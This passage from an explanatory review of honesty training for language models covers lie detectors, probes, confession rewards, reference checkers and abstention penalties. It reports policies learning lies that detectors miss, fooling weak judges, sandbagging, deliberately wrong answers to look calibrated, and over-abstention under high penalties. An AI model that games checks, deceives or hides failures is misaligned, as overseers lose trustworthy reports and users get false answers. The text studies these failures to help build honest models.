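They fitted a reward model to these choices and trained policies against it with GRPO. They also trained policies with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the labelled pairs without a reward model and without sampling new replies. The detector played no further part in training. These were the results for three of the policies, each on 100 prompts:

| Training method | Share of lies caught during labelling | Share of the trained policy's replies that were lies |
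| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The original Llama model lied in about 22% of its replies, often because its instructions said that someone was forcing it to lie. The first and third policies were therefore more honest than the model they started from. With GRPO, policies switched abruptly from mostly honest to mostly deceptive. Below a detection rate of about 70%, more than 85% of replies were typically deceptive, though the stated threshold varies from 60% to 75% across the paper. With DPO, the share of lies rose gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

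The raters' average preferences can't explain why GRPO produced so many lies. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a lie beats the truth in

0.73(1 − t) + 0.12t

of comparisons, which is below one half whenever t is above about 38%. With the detector that caught 57% of lies, truthful replies won about 62% of the comparisons, yet the policy lied almost all the time. This is the blind-spot problem again. GRPO lets the policy try many replies and reinforces those that score well, so it can find the kinds of lie that the detector tends to miss. DPO learns from a fixed set of replies and has much less opportunity to do this.

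A strong KL penalty also greatly reduced deception when the detector was mediocre. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, a strong penalty brought the deception rate close to zero, but with a weak penalty about 90% of the policy's replies were undetected lies. With a detector that caught 91%, the strength of the penalty mattered much less. The penalty helped because it kept the policy close to a mostly honest starting model.

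When Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model on the exact rewards instead of the raters' noisy choices, GRPO needed a detection rate of about 75% instead of 60% to produce an honest policy, because the reward model was better at learning which lies went undetected. More capable reward models might therefore need more accurate detectors, although activation-based detectors also improved slightly with model size, from an AUC of 0.981 with 1 billion parameters to 0.995 with 70 billion.

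The deceptive policies were still partly detectable. Many of their lies got higher detector scores than truthful replies did, so a stricter threshold would have caught more lies but also flagged more truthful replies. Cundy and Gleave recommend detection rates above 90%, a strong KL penalty, methods with little exploration, and a separate monitor that isn't used for labelling.

The raters were simulated, and half of the replies in the data were lies, which is far more than a developer would usually face. A detector is most useful when lies are rare. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 replies are lies, and the detector catches 90% of them with a false alarm rate of 1%. Expert raters would find 900 lies among the 1,890 replies it flagged, compared with about 19 among 1,890 replies chosen at random. But a developer would also have to pay for labels to train the detector, and finding enough lies to label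 could be expensive when they are rare.

### Updating the probe during training

Another option is to train against the probe and keep refitting it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this with Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model. At each step, the model wrote replies, and training pushed its activations towards the side of the probe that indicated honesty. The researchers then refitted the probe to the changed model, using the same labelled examples.

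They measured honesty with MASK, the benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Told in one prompt to write an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model wrote it, while the trained model objected that the claim was false. Honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes, and scores on general tests did not fall. The test had only 100 prompts, and the researchers chose the best versions of the model by MASK score, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

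A new probe fitted after training still separated honest from dishonest replies in the labelled data with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, about the same as before, so training doesn't seem to have hidden the signal from later monitoring. The researchers also trained other models not to comply with harmful requests. When they never updated the probe, the models went on complying even though training had fully succeeded as measured by its objective. When they did update it, the models often produced disrupted text instead of refusing. Replies to the honesty prompts stayed coherent.

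### Rewarding factual accuracy

A model under pressure to lie may know the truth, but many false statements in ordinary answers are mistakes. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reduce such mistakes in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, Google's open model. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro search the web and label claims in the model's long answers as supported or not. Two probes learned to find claims and predict which were false. When these probes flagged a claim, the researchers asked the model to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes scored the retractions and corrections, and the researchers trained the model on those scores, multiplied by ratings of the text's readability and relevance.

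The full system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, but without monitoring, the trained policy made only 10% fewer. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 points came from the corrections themselves. The full system also chose the best of 32 possible corrections for each flagged claim. When the researchers gave the original, untrained model the same monitoring and inserted its corrections, it made roughly 31% fewer false claims.

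The main advantage of the probes is cost. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 calculating rewards for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. The probes also chose better corrections than the model did when it graded its own in words. With 256 candidates, their success rate was nearly 15 percentage points higher. The activations therefore contained useful information that was missing from the model's grades.

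To stop the policy from changing its activations to suit the probes, Prasad and colleagues had the original model read the policy's text and applied the reward probes to that model's activations. Training couldn't alter those activations except through the text. This probably explains why unchanging probes worked here but not in the experiments on harmful requests. The policy could still have learned to write text that fooled the probes, as it could with any reward model, so they made several further checks:

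- Gemini's own checks, which didn't use the probes, showed that the share of successful corrections rose during training.
- The reward probes selected equally good corrections when they read the trained policy's activations instead of the original model's, although this check used only one training run.
- The trained policy made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it hadn't reduced its errors by saying less.
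- Gemini preferred the trained policy's answers in 50.9% of 1,000 blind comparisons, which suggests that their general quality hadn't changed much.

These checks are reassuring for a run of 360 steps, but Prasad and colleagues say that further optimisation might teach a policy to evade the probes. Gemini both supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final results. The researchers audited some of its judgements by hand, but if Gemini regularly accepted a certain kind of false claim, the probes would learn to accept it too and the evaluation wouldn't count it as an error.

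The probes that monitored the answers also missed a lot. On held-out data, the probe for false claims had an AUC of 0.94, well above the range that Yona and colleagues found, perhaps because long answers contain many claims that are easy to classify. In use, 85% of the claims it flagged were false, but it caught only 56% of all false claims. The model corrected 22% of the false claims that the probe caught, retracted 36% and mishandled the rest.

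### A separate reward for confessing

Developers can also ask a model to report its own failures, instead of reading its activations. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to do this. After the model answers, a system message asks for a confession, which lists the instructions and goals the answer should have met, says whether it met them, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. That score doesn't affect the answer's reward, so the model can be rewarded for admitting that an answer was bad even if the answer itself earned a high reward.

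In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect this to favour honesty even if the confession judge is easy to fool. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a cheat has a 50% chance of fooling them, so cheating earns more. When the model confesses, a false denial might also fool the judge 50% of the time, but an honest confession can point to the line where the model cheated. If the judge accepts that evidence more than 50% of the time, confessing honestly earns more than lying.

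OpenAI tested this by using a weak judge for both rewards. The task was to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to claim that its sentences had the right number of words when they didn't, and the judge increasingly accepted these wrong answers. But the model's confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all of its failures. The judge could check a miscounted sentence when the model pointed it out in a confession, even though it couldn't reliably find one itself.

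Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing 4.4% of the time. This appears to be a share of all answers, so the share of violations left unconfessed must be higher. For example, if the model broke its instructions in 40% of answers, it would have left 11% of those violations unconfessed.

### Errors that a confession can't reveal

OpenAI found that nearly all missed confessions came from genuine confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake. Probes face the same limit. The confession judge has no answer key either, so it may accept a sincere but false report.

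It is less clear how well confessions work for made-up facts. Yona and colleagues cite OpenAI's research as evidence that the ability to confess doesn't carry over to hallucinations, but the figures in *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of that research, suggest otherwise. Across five tests for hallucination, the model hallucinated and confessed in 39.2% of cases, and hallucinated without confessing in 2.9%. That means it confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations. It also falsely confessed in 11% of cases, or about a fifth of those in which it hadn't hallucinated. (The published figures add up to only 95.3%, so these rates are approximate.)

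The choice of questions may explain part of the disagreement. According to *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the tests were meant to provoke hallucinations about obscure knowledge. A model may have internal signs that it is guessing when it invents an obscure date, but may have none when it repeats a common misconception from its training data.

A confession can also omit problems that nobody asked about. Barak and colleagues warn that its fixed format may leave out things that a model's written reasoning would reveal. They also found that training seemed to make confessions worse on a test for sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). In most of these cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it did so to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models.

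Confessions also leave the model with an incentive to give convincing wrong answers, because those answers still earn their full reward. The Center for AI Safety warns that using confessions to penalise bad answers could make the confessions less reliable. Suppose a convincing wrong answer earns 0.8 and an honest confession earns 0.5. With separate rewards, the model gets 1.3 for giving the wrong answer and confessing. If confessing cancels the reward for the answer, the model gets only 0.5 for confessing and at least 0.8 for not confessing, so training would favour models that hide their errors.

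## Does checking answers against references and sources solve the problem?

Checking works well for questions with a known answer, especially if the policy loses points for errors and can say "I don't know". In one experiment, this cut a small model's wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4%. Checking answers against documents is less reliable, because the documents can be wrong. A reward model designed to allow for errors in the documents still accepted about 70% of false sentences. Many of the questions people ask have no dependable reference or source to check against.

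### Comparing an answer with a known one

A reference-based reward compares the policy's answer with one the developer already knows is right. A program can do this for a sum or a multiple-choice question. For other questions, a program that looks for an exact match can reject a correct answer because it is worded differently, such as "Britain" when the reference is "the United Kingdom". Developers therefore often use an LLM judge to decide whether the two answers agree. This is much easier than judging an answer without a reference, although Lyu and colleagues showed that a policy can still exploit such a judge.

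Comparing an answer with a reference also checks only the claims the reference covers. If the reference gives only the year of a battle, an answer with the right year and three false statements about the generals can still get full marks.

### Checking claims against documents

A source-based reward doesn't need a prepared answer. The developer retrieves documents about the question, and a model splits the answer into claims and checks each one against the documents. The reward might be the share of claims that the documents support.

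Suppose someone asks about a new migraine drug. The policy replies that a regulator approved it in 2019, that half the people who took it in a trial had fewer migraines, and that it doesn't interact with other painkillers, so it's a good choice during pregnancy.

| Part of the answer | What the checker does | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved in 2019 | Finds the regulator's notice and accepts the claim | Nothing |
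| Half of those who took it improved | Finds the trial report and accepts the claim | Half of those who took a dummy pill improved too |
| No interactions with painkillers | Finds a web page that says so and accepts the claim | The page is out of date and the claim is false |
| A good choice during pregnancy | Treats it as advice and never extracts a claim | The drug is unsafe during pregnancy |

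The checker extracts three claims and finds support for all three, so the answer gets full marks. Better sources would fix the problem in the third row, and more careful extraction would fix the one in the fourth. The second is harder to fix. Its claim is true and misleads only because of what the answer leaves out, so a checker that assesses claims one at a time would not flag it.

A policy can also raise the share of supported claims by padding its answers. An answer with one unsupported claim out of four scores 75%. Adding six easily supported claims raises the score to 90% without removing the unsupported one.

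When the policy is an agent that carries out tasks, the judge may have a record of the agent's actions. But *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that the agent's own account of its work can still influence the judge's verdict.

### Faithful to the source but wrong

Checking an answer against a document measures faithfulness, or how well the answer agrees with the document. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, built a reward model that judges faithfulness and correctness separately. Their examples, translated from Chinese, show all four combinations:

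| | Correct | Incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithful | Vodka can contain up to 96% alcohol, as the document says | A seller who doesn't deliver owes three to ten times the price, as the document wrongly says |
| Unfaithful | 100 grams of ham sausage has about 212 kilocalories, which no document mentions | Sketching a cube teaches students to combine square and round forms |

A scorer that rewarded only faithfulness would accept the false legal claim and reject the true one about sausages.

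A correct document can mislead too. In another example, the question is when the novel *1984* was written, and the document says that it was published in 1949. The policy answers that Orwell wrote it in 1949, but he had written it by 1948. (A strict checker would notice that the document doesn't give the date of writing, so this is partly a failure to check faithfulness carefully.)

Ma and colleagues collected 8,648 answers to questions people had typed into Tencent's search engine. One annotator marked whether each sentence was faithful to the retrieved documents. Another then consulted other sources, such as the web, and marked whether the sentence was correct and why. The reward model, which has 32 billion parameters, learned to follow the same steps, giving each sentence a verdict on faithfulness, then a reason, then a verdict on correctness.

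It detected errors slightly better than a model trained only on the correctness labels. The best version had an F1 score of 0.345, compared with 0.319 for the simpler model. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged sentences that were wrong and the share of wrong sentences that were flagged. Flagging every sentence would score about 0.22, since 12% of the test sentences were wrong. The new model also picked out the worst of about four answers 36.9% of the time, compared with 34.8% for the simpler model and at least 25% for a random choice.

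These scores are low. Using the model's overall accuracy of 86.3%, we can work out that it caught only about 30% of the wrong sentences and that about 41% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. Accepting every sentence would have given a slightly higher accuracy, 87.9%. The task is hard because the model has to detect errors in a document from its own knowledge, whereas the annotators could look things up.

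Even so, the correctness model was useful in training. Ma and colleagues used GRPO to train a policy on its scores, on scores from a preference model that judged usefulness, or on both. GPT-4.1 then counted the answers with no factual errors. On 100 questions from a public Chinese dataset, the count was 66 before training, 76 with the preference model alone, 84 with the correctness model alone and 86 with both. On 94 harder questions from the search engine, the counts in the same order were 48, 53, 50 and 59. With so few questions, some of these differences could be due to chance, particularly on the harder set.

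### When should a policy say "I don't know"?

Even a perfect checker encourages guessing if it gives a wrong answer the same score as no answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) liken language models to students taking an exam. They argue that models keep making things up because both training and the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing.

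The remedy is to deduct points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. If the policy has a probability p of being right, answering earns

p − λ(1 − p)

on average. This is above zero only if

p > λ/(1 + λ).

With a penalty of λ = 1, the policy should answer only if its chance of being right is above 50%. The threshold rises to 75% with λ = 3 and 90% with λ = 9. With λ = 0, which is ordinary right-or-wrong grading, any chance of being right is enough. The peer-reviewed version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), uses the same rule but starts from the developer's desired confidence threshold t and sets the penalty at t/(1 − t).

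The policy doesn't need to calculate p for this to work in training. GRPO reinforces an "I don't know" if its reward of 0 is above the group's average, which happens when the share of right answers, excluding abstentions, is below λ/(1 + λ). For example, with λ = 1, a group of two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions has an average reward of −0.25, so GRPO reinforces abstaining. If four answers are right and two are wrong, the average is 0.25 and GRPO discourages it.

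In practice, however, p is the probability that the checker accepts the answer, which may differ from the probability that the answer is right. Suppose an exact-match program recognises only 45% of right answers. With λ = 1, a policy that is always right would earn an average of 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10, so it would score higher by not answering.

Checkers can also accept false claims, which can make lying score higher than admitting ignorance. The judge in Lyu and colleagues' experiment had a reference answer but accepted false claims of authority 61% of the time. With λ = 1, such a claim would score 0.61 − 0.39 = 0.22 on average, more than an honest "I don't know". With λ = 3, it would score −0.56. For a checker that accepts 70% of false sentences, as Ma and colleagues' model did, the penalty would have to exceed about 2.3 before a false sentence scored lower, on average, than saying nothing.

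### Training with a penalty for errors

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the rule with λ = 1 on factual questions. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using an LLM judge to check its answers against references. As a baseline, they trained another copy with a reward of +1 for right answers and −1 for everything else, including "I don't know".

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
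| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **With retrieved documents** | | | |
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Reward with abstention | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| **Without documents** | | | |
| Before training | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0.0% |
| Reward with abstention | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

Right-or-wrong training almost eliminated "I don't know", as Kalai and colleagues' argument predicts. Without documents, most of the abstentions became errors, with wrong answers rising by 12.7 percentage points and right ones by only 2.7. With documents, allowing abstention reduced right answers by 3.7 percentage points and wrong ones by 20.1. On a set of questions that almost no version of the model could answer, the policy trained to abstain said "I don't know" 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%.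 The policy trained with the right-or-wrong reward was wrong nearly every time.

The behavior carried over to other factual questions. On MuSiQue, a test that requires combining several facts, wrong answers fell from 73.0% to 15.9% with documents, and right answers rose from 12.5% to 15.0%.

Wei and colleagues also tried replacing the LLM judge with a simple rule for matching answers to the reference. The policy then gave wrong answers to only 3.6% of the questions, but their scores imply that it got almost none right and abstained on about 96%. We would expect this if the rule rejected too many right answers.

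They found that a reward of 0 for abstaining gave better results than −0.5 or 0.5, partly because their main measure, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, also counts abstentions as 0. With a reward of 0.5, the policy was wrong less often (15.8%) but right less often too (50.5%). A developer who cared more about avoiding errors might prefer the 0.5 reward.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, instead varied the penalty for wrong answers, in a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They first tried only telling models about the penalty. Eleven leading models of the time answered maths, medical and science questions after being told that a wrong answer would lose them up to 100 points and that they could abstain. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and were wrong more than 10% of the time.

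Training had a much larger effect. Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition maths, each with a different penalty. These are the results on 2,538 problems, with 16 attempts at each:

| Penalty λ | Confidence needed | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 88.6% | 11.4% | About 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | About 6% |
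| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

Adding a penalty of λ = 1 nearly halved the errors and reduced right answers by only 1 point. Raising λ from 1 to 10 removed another 3.5 points of errors but reduced right answers by almost 25 points. That is worthwhile only if errors are very harmful. If each error cancels out 10 right answers, the λ = 10 model scores about 35 per 100 problems and the λ = 1 model about 25. If each error cancels out only one, the λ = 10 model scores about 60 and the λ = 1 model about 81.

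A very high penalty can also stop a policy from answering at all. On logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with λ = 20 ended up abstaining on everything. With λ = 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80, but on only 10% by step 300. Early in training, a policy is rarely confident enough to justify an answer, and once it stops answering, it gets no feedback on which puzzles it could solve. This is probably why the λ = 20 model never started answering again.

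Users can also undo the model's caution by asking again. When Mohamadi and colleagues repeated each logic puzzle until the λ = 1 model answered, up to 64 times, right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. But responses that were neither right nor abstentions also rose, from 3% to 7%, and most of these were wrong answers. Developers can't easily adjust the caution for each user either. A single model trained with the penalty stated in the prompt changed its abstention rate by only 8 points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 points for the separately trained models.

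### Giving up to look well calibrated

Instead of abstaining, a policy could always answer and state its confidence, so that users can decide whether to rely on the answer. But Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that rewarding accurate confidence can create an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. A policy that answers "Unknown" with a stated confidence of 0 is perfectly calibrated, because the answer is certain to be wrong.

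One of the rewards they tested gives 1 − k(1 − c)² for a right answer and −kc² for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence and k is the weight on calibration. A policy that honestly states its probability of being right, p, earns

p − kp(1 − p)

on average. If k = 1, this equals p², which is never negative, so trying always pays. If k = 2, it equals p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. On a question that the policy has a 30% chance of getting right, an honest attempt then earns −0.12, and giving up with a confidence of 0 earns 0.

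Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with these rewards on questions about sets of documents, from which they had removed two documents at random. The questions were harder if the missing documents were relevant. This is how often the trained models were right:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| With confidence, k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
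| With confidence, k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

With k = 2, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on the easy questions and more than half on the hard ones, which suggests that it attempted questions selectively. On one set of maths problems, it gave up on almost every problem, although a model trained only for correctness got 39% to 53% right. On another set, accuracy barely changed, even on hard problems that the model usually got wrong. Tan and colleagues leave it to later work to explain when this happens.

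The cutoff of one half matches the one in the abstention rule with λ = 1, so a developer who wanted the policy to abstain might not mind some of this behaviour. But these developers wanted an attempt and an honest probability, because an answer with a 40% chance of being right can be useful to someone who can check it. In both kinds of training, the policy can also stop attempting questions it would have learned to answer with more practice.

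### Questions with nothing to check against

Reinforced Hesitation assumes that every question has a verifiable answer. Many don't, or not at the time of training:

- Nobody yet knows the answer to an open research problem or whether a new company will succeed.
- Sources disagree about why a war started or whether a policy worked.
- The relevant facts may be private, such as why someone's colleague has stopped replying to them.
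- A business plan or a piece of career advice can be good or bad in many ways, and no single reference covers them all.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of Kalai and colleagues' work, acknowledges that some real-world questions are unanswerable however capable the model is, but says a model can abstain instead of making up an answer. To reward that, the scorer has to identify the question as unanswerable. Without a reference, it can't distinguish an unfounded guess from a correct answer that it doesn't recognise.

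Developers still have to rely on a reward model or an LLM judge to grade advice, explanations and forecasts. They may hope that a policy trained on checkable questions will be equally careful with these. Wei and colleagues' results on MuSiQue are encouraging, but those questions also have reference answers, so they don't test this directly.
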